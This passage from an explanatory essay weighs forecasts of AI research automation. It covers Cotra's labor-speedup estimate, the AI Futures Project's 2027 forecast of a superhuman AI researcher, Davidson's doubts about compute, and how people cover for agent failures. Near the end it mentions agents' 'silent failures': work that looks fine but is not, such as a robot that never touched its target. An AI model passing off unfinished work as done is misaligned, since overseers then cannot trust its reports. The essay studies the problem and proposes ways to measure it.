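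The estimate of 4 to 9 depends heavily on the square root. If labor counted for 70% instead of half, it would fall to about 2.7 to 4.8. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain. Even so, an AI that only typed the code would be unlikely to make a researcher ten times as fast.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further. They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 80% of one doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4%. They now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human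 researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

They reached this with several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in labor per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
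| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the speedups that staff report | mid-2028 |

The forecasts agree fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be. Several use data or self-reports from Anthropic, and others start from METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, so an error in any of these sources would shift several forecasts in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues themselves think the self-reports may be too optimistic. However, most of the methods leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, which could make the forecasts too pessimistic.

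The forecast also implies that the surviving failures will be fixed, since a company would not prefer AI researchers to the best people if they still dropped good ideas after one weak test. Extending the trend in research taste assumes that such weaknesses will keep shrinking at their recent rate. That may well happen, but METR's assessment provides little direct evidence for it. The forecast will have been wrong if agents are still as bad at open questions at the end of 2027 as they were in the shadow evaluations.

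In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that full automation now looks much closer but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. METR's result is evidence against the extreme view that extra research labor hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. It does not test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute would limit the speedup to several times today's pace.

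### People who cover for the failures

Both hypotheses leave out how people use these agents. AI may speed up research greatly while its failures remain, because people do the parts it does badly. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argued in March that AI would bring a year or more of rapid progress without a fast takeoff.

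Accounts from inside Anthropic fit this well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company moved from people writing all the code, to chatbots that suggested snippets, to agents that edit whole files. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and much of the work had become directing and reviewing what Claude wrote. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Trying more ideas makes up for choosing them poorly, as long as someone can recognize the good result.

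Suppose a researcher spends 80% of their time on implementation and 20% on choosing and interpreting experiments. If AI makes implementation ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the judgment, the work takes 28% as long, so the researcher is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if implementation were instant, the researcher would be only five times as fast.

This makes the disagreement with Cotra testable. If she is right about the tenfold gain in labor, work that AI does not speed up at all took at most a tenth of researchers' time before AI. That would mean either that judgment was always a small part of the job or that AI already helps a good deal with it. If the real gain is closer to threefold or fourfold, people could be doing nearly all of the judging themselves.

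Covering for an agent also takes time, and how much depends on the kind of failure. A person can deal with a visible failure when it turns up. With a silent failure, like the robot that never touched its target, someone has to keep checking work that looks fine, which uses up much of the time the agent saved. As agents produce more, this checking will take longer unless silent failures become rarer.

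Published productivity figures do not show whether the surviving failures reflect a lack of general intelligence or gaps that can be fixed. A developer could test this by recording how many hours of human attention each finished project takes, and how many of those hours are spent catching errors that no agent had flagged. If the hours spent catching such errors fall from one model generation to the next on comparable projects, the gaps are closing, whatever their cause. If they stay flat while output rises, people are still supplying judgment that the agents lack.
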